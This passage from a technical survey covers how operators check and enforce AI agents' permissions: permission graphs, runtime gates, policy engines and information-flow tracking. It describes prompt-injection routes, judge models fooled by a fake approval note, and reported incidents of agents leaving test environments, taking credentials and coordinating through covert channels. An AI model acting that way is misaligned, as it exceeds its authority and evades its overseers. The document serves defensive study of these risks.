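The team confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed several tools. Without chain extraction, the method found only 63. Reviewers who test tools one at a time would miss more than four fifths of these vulnerabilities.

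In a hand-checked sample of 200 chains, 714 of 740 edges were correct, a precision of 96.49%. The study doesn't report recall, and two of its steps would lower recall in a worst-case check. Step 3 removes chains that make no sense as a task, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index, but a hijacked agent could still run them. Step 1 leaves out tools whose risky operation has fixed inputs. It would miss a tool that always runs the same deployment script, even though the operator may want to forbid running that script. Both choices are reasonable for finding bugs, which is the method's purpose.

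The tests also show why an operator should keep an edge even if the model refuses to use it. For a sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the first version of the test input worked in 18.2% of trials, compared with 88.6% after the program varied the input.

Despite its title, *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) starts with a fixed list of dangerous operations. It then gathers evidence about each operation, including which inputs could influence it, which safeguards surround it and what privileges it has. In 67 code repositories, Cui's program found 23,866 candidate operations. It found evidence of a link to an input for 41.15% of them and of a possible safeguard for 12.88%.

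It recovered no evidence about privileges. Code can show that a tool runs a system command, but the account the command runs under usually depends on how somebody deploys the tool. The operator has to add this information from the declared permissions before the result can serve as a permission graph.

The operations outside the 41.15% may still depend on outside input. The program found a link for 84% of operations that write files but for less than 2% of those that control a browser. This difference probably has more to do with which code the program can follow than with browsers, since it traces values only within a local stretch of code. A worst-case check therefore has to count "no evidence of a link" as an edge. This will cause false alarms. Of 22 sensitive behaviours that Cui reproduced, 20 had protections or limits on their use and did not qualify as vulnerabilities.

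### The language model as a node

All these methods have a gap in the middle of the graph, where the model connects one tool call to the next. Tool results go into the model's context, the text it reads before choosing its next step, and the model then writes the arguments for the next call. No source code describes how the results affect those arguments. For example, a sentence in a ticket could change the address the agent sends a message to twenty steps later.

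If the operator assumes that any text can shape any later call, the model becomes a hub in the data graph. With 50 tools, the 50 edges into the model and 50 out of it represent 2,500 possible flows, from every tool to every tool. Anything the agent can read can then reach any tool it can call, so searching for a data path adds nothing. The operator only needs to know whether the agent can obtain both the tool that reads the data and the tool that sends it out, which the closure already shows.

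The hub connects data, but the permission graph stays sparse. Text in a ticket may lead an agent to use a mail tool it already has, but it can't give the agent a mail tool it lacks unless the text contains a credential.

In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to remove some of the hub's edges. They treat a call to a model as a template with slots that the program fills in, and ask whether the content of each slot affects the output. They define 25 types of flow, based on how much of the content survives (on a five-level scale) and whether the output is prose, structured data or something a computer can run.

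| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact words | The output repeats the phrase "GDP of France" |
| The meaning | The output describes a login bug in different words |
| The main points | The output is a two-sentence summary of a long document |
| A single signal | A product review becomes a score of 4 |
| Nothing | The output shows no trace of the content |

A single signal can be enough for an attack. For example, if a model reads a change request and answers "approve" or "reject", that one word determines whether the agent gets a change ticket.

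Three language models labelled 8,119 slots from real programs, and the majority label was "fully blocked" for 7% of them. The researchers then used 353 pairs of a slot and a dangerous operation to test whether the labels help predict which slots could carry an attacker's text to the operation. Three reviewers judged 110 of the pairs to be real routes.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Real routes missed |
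|---|---|---|---|
| Assume every flow is possible | 31.2% | 100% | 0 |
| Ask GPT-5.5 directly | 69.4% | 39.1% | 67 |
| Ask DeepSeek directly | 58.1% | 68.2% | 35 |
| Use the flow types, then ask GPT-5.5 about the code | 72.5% | 93.6% | 7 |

A method that assumes every flow exists misses no routes, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false. Asking a model directly misses far too many routes for a safety check. The combined method first drops the slots that don't affect the output, then checks only whether the output can reach the dangerous operation. The first step can't have dropped many pairs, since only 30 of the 353 were labeled "ignored", the most common blocking label. Much of the improvement probably comes from splitting one hard question into two easier ones. The paper also lists 17 missed routes in its discussion of errors, but that count does not match its reported recall.

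The labels are less reliable for worst-case checks because they describe what models did with ordinary content. A model that ignores an ordinary product description may not ignore one that contains instructions. Of the 30 pairs labelled "ignored", 4 were real routes. An operator who needs to rely on an "unreachable" result should therefore keep every edge into the model. The labels are still useful for deciding which alarms to look at first. For example, 52 of the 61 pairs in which the model turned a slot's content into program code were real routes.

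### Shells and code interpreters

A shell tool accepts any command as text and runs it. Its description may list a single input, "command", from which an operator can't learn what the tool can reach. In a permission graph, the tool needs edges to everything its operating-system account can access: the files it can read, any credentials in those files, and every service it can contact over the network. A code interpreter needs the same edges unless somebody has restricted it.

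A shell is therefore a hub for permissions as well as data. The coding agent's pipeline is also one, because it runs any command under the deployment role. If an agent's shell and 50 narrow tools all run under the same account, the tools add little or nothing to what the agent can reach.

An agent can also get the equivalent of a shell by combining tools that look harmless. Suppose the coding agent may edit the repository and run its tests but may not run other commands. The tests are programs stored in the repository, so the agent can write a test containing any code and run it. "Edit the repository" and "run the tests" together give "run any program under the test account", which is a conjunctive rule. A short list of allowed commands has the same problem if one of them can start other programs.

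Sophos, a security company, found that a widely used add-on that lets coding agents control a web browser ran a chain of commands on customers' machines that decrypted sensitive data stored by the browser. Among the cases where Sophos's software blocked agent-started processes from accessing credentials, 42.6%, counted by machine, fell under the rule against decrypting browser credentials. An operator who grants browser control should therefore consider adding edges to every account whose login the browser has saved.

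### Does Rice's theorem rule out the check?

Some researchers argue that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour in advance, because of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. This applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends on what programs do and not on how they are written. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example "this agent only accesses approved APIs", where an API is an interface through which programs use a service.

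Rice's original theorem is about the results that programs compute. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a version about the actions a program takes while running, even if it never finishes. This version fits agents better because an agent can take an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email, partway through a task.

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to permissions. Suppose a verifier could tell whether any given agent will ever do something its permissions forbid. For any Turing machine *M* and input *w*, we can build an agent with instructions to ignore everything else, simulate *M* on *w*, and delete the system's files if *M* halts. The agent attempts the forbidden deletion exactly when *M* halts, so the verifier could decide whether *M* halts on *w*. No algorithm can decide this for every *M* and *w*, so no such verifier exists.

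The reachability check works for this agent because it tests what the agent has the authority to do, while the theorem is about what an agent will do. If the agent's permissions let it delete the files, or obtain the right to delete them, the answer is yes, whether or not *M* halts. Otherwise the answer is no, because the system will refuse the deletion even if the agent finishes its simulation and requests it.

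*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) bases a design on this reply. Programs may compute anything, but they can affect the outside world only by submitting a structured request. The system allows or refuses each request based on the request itself and the permission it needs, so it never has to analyse the program that produced it.

Shi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that fixed permissions are "structurally incapable" of governing agents. This doesn't follow from the proof, because a system can refuse a deletion without having predicted it. They are right, though, that permissions don't determine how an agent uses its access. An agent can use the same email permission to summarise meeting notes or to look for password-reset links.

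Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that there is a clear yes or no answer to whether an action stays within a budget or uses only authorised tools, but that whether the user wanted the action can only be estimated. Their reason for the second claim is that nobody has a formal definition of intent to check the action against, so they don't need Rice's theorem to support it.

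The reply to Rice works only if the system enforces permissions on every route to the outside world. In McCann's design, a tool with its own network connection could act without submitting a request. The rules must also be simple enough to analyse. When agents can create accounts and the rules compare them, the reachability question can become undecidable, as it can for the access matrix.

Rice's theorem applies to finding edges in code. Whether a tool can ever return a password is a question about what a program does, so no analyser can answer it correctly for every tool. Each one must miss some edges, report some that don't exist, or sometimes fail to give an answer. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) notes that exact evaluation is possible for finite models, but such models can be far too large to search case by case. With 50 tools and ten possible inputs for each,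 there are about 10⁵⁴ sequences of 20 calls.

An operator can avoid analysing each tool's code by giving the tool an edge to everything its account is permitted to do. Because the system enforces those permissions, a mistake about what the tool does can't make the operator miss a route. This method raises false alarms whenever an account has more permissions than its tool needs, but those alarms show the operator which accounts to restrict.

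### What logs show

Edges taken from logs have high precision because the agent took those steps, but their recall is limited because logs contain only what has already happened.

Coding agents generate many commands to log. Trent (2026), in *One Prompt, Ten Commands*, reports data from BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling agents' privileges. Over four weeks, coding agents on its customers' computers requested about 1.28 million shell commands in response to 132,000 prompts, or nearly ten per prompt, though not all of the commands necessarily ran. Of the people using coding agents, 85% had set up at least one MCP server. Those users had 4.35 servers on average, and one had 36. BeyondTrust's customers may not be typical, but the figures suggest that two employees with the same job can have agents with very different graphs, depending on what each has installed.

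Even a log of 132,000 prompts is weak evidence that a step can't happen. If the step never occurred in the log, an operator can be 95% confident that it would occur in fewer than about 1 in 44,000 similar prompts. This estimate doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random from the same source.

Logs can still help an operator estimate how often ordinary use will involve an edge that the logs don't contain. To check whether their 25 flow types were enough, Xu and colleagues counted the types that appeared in only one of 1,140 files. There was one, so they estimated a 1 in 1,140 chance that the next file would need a new type. This method, the Good–Turing estimator, also works for edges. If 40 edges appear exactly once in a log of 10,000 steps, about 0.4% of future steps will use an edge that isn't in the log. At ten steps per prompt, that is about one prompt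 in 25.

### Edges that nobody had drawn

In 2026, several organisations reported agents that went beyond their intended authority:

- In 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping their sandbox, according to Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*.
- In July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation left their test environment, collected credentials and moved through the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose own account The Hacker News summarises.
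- Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the internet from other organisations' test setups and gained unauthorised access to real systems, as Bhushan also relates.

A check before the run could have caught the first case. The agents already had internet access, so a search for "act on public websites" would have shown that they could do this. The operators' mistake was to grant more access than the exercise needed.

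The Hugging Face case would have been much harder to catch because the agents exploited weaknesses in production systems, so some of their steps would not have been on any list of intended permissions. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, which is close to the worst-case assumption of an adversary with unlimited patience.

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the same incident and found another kind of edge. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to run in isolation had discovered a way to communicate through shared infrastructure that nobody had designed for that purpose. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. An operator should therefore check agents together if they can write to the same storage, queue or cache.

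An operator can test whether the extraction misses some kinds of edges by planting known examples. They might hide 20 harmless, marked credentials in repositories, logs and browser profiles, then run the extraction and count how many it finds. If it finds 18, its recall for edges of those kinds is about 90%.

Comparing two independent methods gives another estimate of how many edges are missing. Suppose one method finds 60 edges, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second method found two thirds of the first one's edges, so its 50 edges are probably about two thirds of the total, or 75. Together the two methods found 70, which leaves about five missing. The estimate is too low if both methods overlook the same kinds of edge, and a channel like the one those 1,200 agents found would probably be missing from both lists.

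## Keeping the check tractable by design, and checking at run time

An operator who designs a system can avoid most of the hard cases in advance. Five restrictions help most, though each reduces what the agent can do.

| Restriction | What the operator gains | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Only administrators create accounts | The list of permissions stays finite, so the undecidable cases cannot arise | It cannot give each of 200 parallel workers its own account |
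| Every delegation preserves or narrows authority | The root grant bounds the whole chain | It cannot give a helper a right that it lacks itself |
| Scopes come from a short, fixed list | The check remains a search of a small graph | It cannot request just the one document it finds it needs |
| Few rules need several permissions at once | The cheapest repair is easier to find | Some actions it could have taken with approval are now refused outright |
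| No general-purpose shell | Each tool has only a few edges | It cannot write a short script for a job that no tool covers |

Attenuation requires the planning agent to hold the deployment role to pass it on, even if only the release helper below it needs the role. An operator can avoid this by granting the role directly to the helper, but this adds another root grant to the check.

Limiting joint requirements brings the smallest benefit, because the closure takes linear time anyway. Dropping a two-person approval to simplify the check would lose more than it gains. The shell is the hardest to give up, at least for a coding agent. The operator can instead run the shell in an isolated container, under an account with no credentials and no network access. The agent can then run tests but can't download a missing library.

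Withholding a tool is more reliable than instructing a model not to use it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) makes this distinction and describes a system that chooses which tools to offer at each step. For such a system, a check before the run should include every tool the system might offer at any step.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on its plan. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a report that an agent can prepare locally or with a hosted service. Using the hosted service discloses the records to another company, so even the smallest set of permissions for that plan is larger than the task requires. Wei and Xiong argue that a grant should therefore list permitted effects instead of tools. They point out that an instruction to send one summary to Alice can result in a credential for sending any mail, and the mail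 service then checks only that the credential is valid.

### Permissions for one task at a time

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tested a system that narrows permissions for each task. The study used 600 written requests from an invented company with six departments. Each request was labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. The system grants a permission only if it is within the department's fixed limits, a classifier predicts from the request that the task needs it, and no banned combination rules it out. The classifier is a language model with 355 million parameters, trained on 500 of the requests and tested on the other 100.

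Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31 across all 15. The department ceilings removed 27.9% of that total, the classifier removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%. The classifier left an average weight of 4.89 per task, of which 0.53 came from permissions the task didn't need.

But the classifier also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and adding the ceilings raised this to 23%. Those tasks would fail or wait for someone to grant the missing permissions, although no agent ran them in the study. At the same thresholds, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission in 14% of tasks but left more unneeded weight, 0.91. Noyan's standard for deployment was under 10% of tasks affected and a precision of at least 0.90, and neither model met it at any setting.

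Banning combinations had no effect while the classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a banned pair. Without the classifier, the bans reduced the weight of three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both halves of the pair. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second half would have allowed those 56 tasks.

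The 84.4% measures which permissions the system removed, not what the remaining ones lead to. A bug-fixing task still needs "read the repository", and in the original example that permission alone leads to the production database, so the operator still has to compute closures. Starting with the department's ceiling is safest, because a smaller set of permissions never has a larger closure. If the ceiling is safe, so is every task in the department, even when an attacker's request makes the classifier grant too much.

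### Finding the cheapest repair

When the check finds a route to *F*, the operator has to decide what to remove. In a permission graph, the least disruptive repair is a minimum cut, the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no path from the start to *F*.

Suppose the repository in the original example also contains an old script with the deployment role's password. The operator estimates how much effort it would take to remove each edge on a route to production.

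| Edge | How to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository → pipeline token | Replace the token and store it elsewhere | 1 |
| Read the repository → deployment role | Change the password and store it elsewhere | 2 |
| Pipeline token → run the pipeline | Make the pipeline check who is calling | 4 |
| Run the pipeline → deployment role | Run submitted commands under a weaker account | 8 |
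| Deployment role → write to production | Stop automated releases | 20 |

Removing the last edge would be enough on its own, but it costs 20. Removing the first two costs 3.

No repair can cost less than 3. If each edge's cost is treated as the capacity of a pipe, the route through the token can carry 1 unit of water from the start to the production database, and the route through the password can carry 2. Every unit must pass through at least one removed edge, so the removed edges must cost at least 3 in total. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow always equals the lowest total cost of a cut, and standard algorithms find both in polynomial time. To include the agent's starting grants among the possible removals, the operator adds a node with an edge to each grant and sets that edge's cost to the cost of withdrawing the grant.

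The problem is harder when one action removes several edges, such as disabling a credential that many agents use. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding the minimum-weight set of such actions is NP-hard. One flow calculation is still enough if each action affects a single node and the sets of edges removed by any two actions there are either nested or separate. Pausing a task and blocking its messages are nested because a paused task sends no messages. If *y* actions don't fit this pattern, the program can try all 2^*y* combinations of them.

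Conjunctive rules also make the problem NP-hard, even if the operator only wants to withdraw as few starting grants as possible. The proof uses the hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest items that include at least one member of every set in a collection. *Trust a Few* (2026) notes that choosing defences against every attack is a problem of this kind. To turn any hitting set problem into a permission problem:

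- create a permission for each item and let the agent start with all of them;
- for each set, add a rule in which all its members together give *f*.

The agent can obtain *f* exactly when it still has every permission in at least one of the sets. The operator therefore blocks *f* exactly when they withdraw at least one permission from every set, so the smallest withdrawal that works is a smallest hitting set. Finding one is NP-hard even when every set has two members, so rules with two inputs are enough to make the operator's problem NP-hard. In a permission graph, the operator has to withdraw every starting permission that has a path to *f*, so there is no choice to make.

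A program can still find small repairs quickly. If *f* is in the closure, the program drops starting permissions that aren't needed to reach *f*, one at a time, until the rest form a minimal unsafe set. At least one member of that set must be withdrawn, so the program tries removing each in turn and repeats the process after each removal. If these sets have at most four members and three withdrawals are enough, the program examines at most 85 sets of starting permissions.

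Changing a rule may disrupt the agent's work less than withdrawing a grant. For example, if the company has a person approve change tickets instead of the web form, it blocks that route to production and the agent can continue fixing bugs.

### Rechecking after a change

In a monotone system, half of all possible changes need no new check.

| Change | *F* was unreachable | *F* was reachable |
|---|---|---|
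| Add a rule | Recheck if the agent can obtain all the rule's inputs | Still reachable |
| Remove a rule | Still unreachable | Recompute the closure |

A new tool may add several rules. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows that a program can reuse the stored closure when a rule is added. If any of the rule's inputs is missing from the closure, the closure stays the same for now, but the program must keep the rule because a later grant could supply that input. If all the inputs are present, the program adds the rule's output to the closure and continues computing the closure from there.

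After a removal, the simplest method is to recompute the agent's permissions from its grants. Counting the rules that still support each permission can give the wrong answer. In the original example, both the repository and the build logs contain the pipeline token. If the company removes the token from the repository, the count still includes the rule that supplies it from the logs. But the agent can read the logs only after running the pipeline, which requires the token. Recomputing finds only the two permissions that the agent began with.

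Spera also states that changing one rule can change the number of extra permissions an agent needs to reach a goal by at most the number of permissions the rule grants. This is true only because the definition lets the agent acquire the goal itself as a permission, so it never needs more than one. If the definition excludes the goal, a single rule can remove the whole safety margin. For example, if writing to production requires ten sign-offs and the agent has none, adding a tool that writes to production directly reduces the margin from ten to zero.

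An updated tool counts as a removal followed by an addition, even if its name and inputs stay the same. Wei and Xiong recommend rechecking whenever a tool's version changes.

### Gates that judge the next step

A gate is software that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. It has to evaluate only the next action, while a check before the run has to cover every possible sequence of actions.

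Ray proves exactly which policies a gate can enforce, assuming the gate can trust the facts it uses. Enforcing a policy means that no run ever breaks it and that the gate never interferes with a run that would have complied. Apart from policies that no run can satisfy, a gate can do this exactly when two conditions hold:

- every violation happens at a definite step, and nothing later can put it right (this is called a safety policy);
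- the gate's stored state is enough to distinguish acceptable histories from unacceptable ones.

If both hold, the gate updates its state after each action and blocks any action that would make the history unacceptable. A blocked action has no effect, so the history stays acceptable.

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition, because the agent may never confirm a payment the gate allows, and blocking the payment may stop an agent that would have confirmed it. A spending cap for each recipient fails the second condition if the gate can store only ten totals and the agent can pay anyone.

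A policy can be easy to enforce at run time even when no algorithm can analyse it in general, as with Ray's two-counter policies. The gate can read both counters' current values, say 7 and 0. It computes how the proposed action would change them and blocks the action if the result is forbidden. Similarly, we can see whether a program has stopped even when we can't predict whether it will.

### Exact rules and judged rules

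Software can decide exactly whether a payment exceeds a cap or whether the user has revoked access. There is no exact test for whether an email contains personal information, so a model has to judge that, and the gate is then only as reliable as the model.

Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. To meet a 5% target for missed violations, every judge had to block every instruction. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. In another test, Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. This raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The judges saw the instructions without the surrounding task, so they might do better with more context.

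Ray then put two judges in front of a working agent and ran 949 episodes for each condition.

| Judge | Calls gated | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Model with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The stricter judge stopped most attacks, but the agent completed over a quarter fewer tasks. Much of the protection may come from blocking so many calls. If a gate blocked 78% of calls at random, an attack that depended on one call would succeed about 1% of the time instead of 4.7%. The improvement with the more lenient judge could be due to chance.

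Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray compared 389 episodes with and without the strict judge and found 34 attacks that succeeded only without it and 5 that succeeded only with it. An operator therefore can't predict how well a gate will work from logs of an agent that ran without one.

A check with several rules should block any action that breaks even one of them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared this approach with adding up weighted warnings, using 174 invented cases in which a coding agent tried to write a file. The weighted score, with its example settings, let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. It matched the stricter approach only when its threshold was low enough for any single warning to block an action. On 124 new cases written by another company's model, both approaches let through 35 of 79 harmful actions because neither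 had a detector for what was wrong with them. Similarly, a check before the run can't find a route if one of its edges is missing from the graph.

### Policy engines based on Datalog

Some rules depend on how an action came about. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that enforces such rules, which operators write in Datalog. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph, with an edge from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before an action takes effect, FORGE evaluates the rules on this graph. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it.

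For the coding agent, the company could forbid any write to production that untrusted text may have influenced. This takes three rules:

- an event is tainted if it is untrusted input;
- an event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event;
- FORGE denies a write to production if the write is tainted.

Suppose the agent reads an untrusted ticket, writes a database command and tries to run it. FORGE treats a model's output as depending on everything in its context, so the ticket taints the command and FORGE blocks the command. The same command would pass in a session where the agent had read nothing untrusted. The taint rules amount to a path search, as in a permission graph, but this graph contains only past events. The search always finishes, and with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server.

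In one test, a group of agents were allowed to query a drug database only after a supervisor agent approved. With only written instructions, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still answered all 15 questions correctly. FORGE returns a reason with each refusal, so an agent can correct its mistake. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, this helped raise the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%.

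FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate and the graph records every relevant event and dependency. A program that opens its own network connection can bypass the gate. FORGE may also miss a dependency if a tool internally runs several tasks at once. It can't correct a policy that permits something dangerous. In the AgentDojo tests, it didn't check the agent's final written reply, and the few attacks that still worked did so through that reply.

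### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control labels data and limits what an agent can do with data that carries each label. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one such design, CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for the whole task. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call.

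Suppose a user asks for a build summary to go to Ann, and a ticket contains an instruction to send it to someone else. The ticket can't change the plan, because the privileged model never reads it. If the plan takes an address from the ticket, the interpreter tracks where the address came from and can block its use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email, which would let the message go to any address. It also notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python, where features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow.

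This protection reduces what the agent can do. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that an agent completed 48% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 69% with AuthGraph, the system it introduces, at similar security. AuthGraph specifies which tool each important value may come from. For example, a flight number must come from the flight search, not a hotel listing. Wang, Li and Tian also write that CaMeL doesn't track where values come from, which contradicts both descriptions above.

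Knowing where content came from does not show whether it is true. AuthGraph doesn't cover attacks that alter the flight search results themselves, or tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever an email says.

Another design, FIDES, blocks important actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. Palumbo and colleagues compared FIDES's policy with their own, which checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. FORGE enforced both policies on AgentDojo, with an agent that repeated the user's request after each tool result.

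| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Also limiting the agent to tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Also enforcing FORGE's own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| Also enforcing FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FIDES's policy loses so many tasks partly because labels accumulate. Each output inherits the labels of all its inputs, so after a while almost everything the agent produces counts as untrusted. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds in simulations that the number of agents and the way they share tools strongly affect the loss, but that better design can't eliminate it. The system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

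Removing labels risks dropping one that matters. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affect a model's output and keeps only their labels. It removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes, and none of 34 attack calls got through. Another approach restricts an agent only after it has read something untrusted. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks and completed about twice as many as CaMeL did, with both systems' policies switched on.

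### Containing a fault that has already spread

A gate may identify data as wrong only after other agents have used it. Airlock, a system by Zhan and colleagues, traces which agents the data has reached. It can then pause all of those agents or compute a minimum cut between them and the actions it must prevent. The cut includes only measures that will take effect in time.

In 54 test runs with a fault, both methods prevented every harmful action after the alert. Stopping only the faulty agent's team did so in 15 of them. In a smart-home test where an agent had read a false calendar entry, pausing every affected agent left all six of a user's questions unanswered, while the minimum cut blocked the lamp commands and let the assistant answer five correctly. Airlock depends on up-to-date records. When the researchers spread the agents over 63 simulated sites, the central log fell up to 90 seconds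 behind, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided harm after the alert.

### Half-finished work

A gate that checks only the next step can stop a task at a bad moment. In November 2026, Bhatia and Neuman gave the example of an agent that is allowed to pay a holding deposit on a flat and send the documents needed for the application. After it pays, the letting agency's agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification. The gate correctly blocks this and ends the task, so the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided to hand over the data to avoid losing the deposit.

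Bhatia and Neuman propose that a token permitting a costly action should also carry instructions and authority for undoing it. An agent at another company could then cancel a pending charge without having seen the original plan. When an action can't be undone, the system should explain the choice to the user before it gives up. They acknowledge that the user may be asleep, and suspect that developers might weaken their earlier checks if recovery is easy, although nobody has measured this.

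A check before the run can prevent some of these failures. The operator can run the reachability search with the task's goal as the target, and forbid irreversible steps if the agent has no permitted way to finish. This search needs an accurate model of the rules, because an over-approximation, which is safe when checking for forbidden capabilities, may show a way to finish that doesn't exist. Even an accurate model of the user's permissions wouldn't have predicted what the letting agency would demand.
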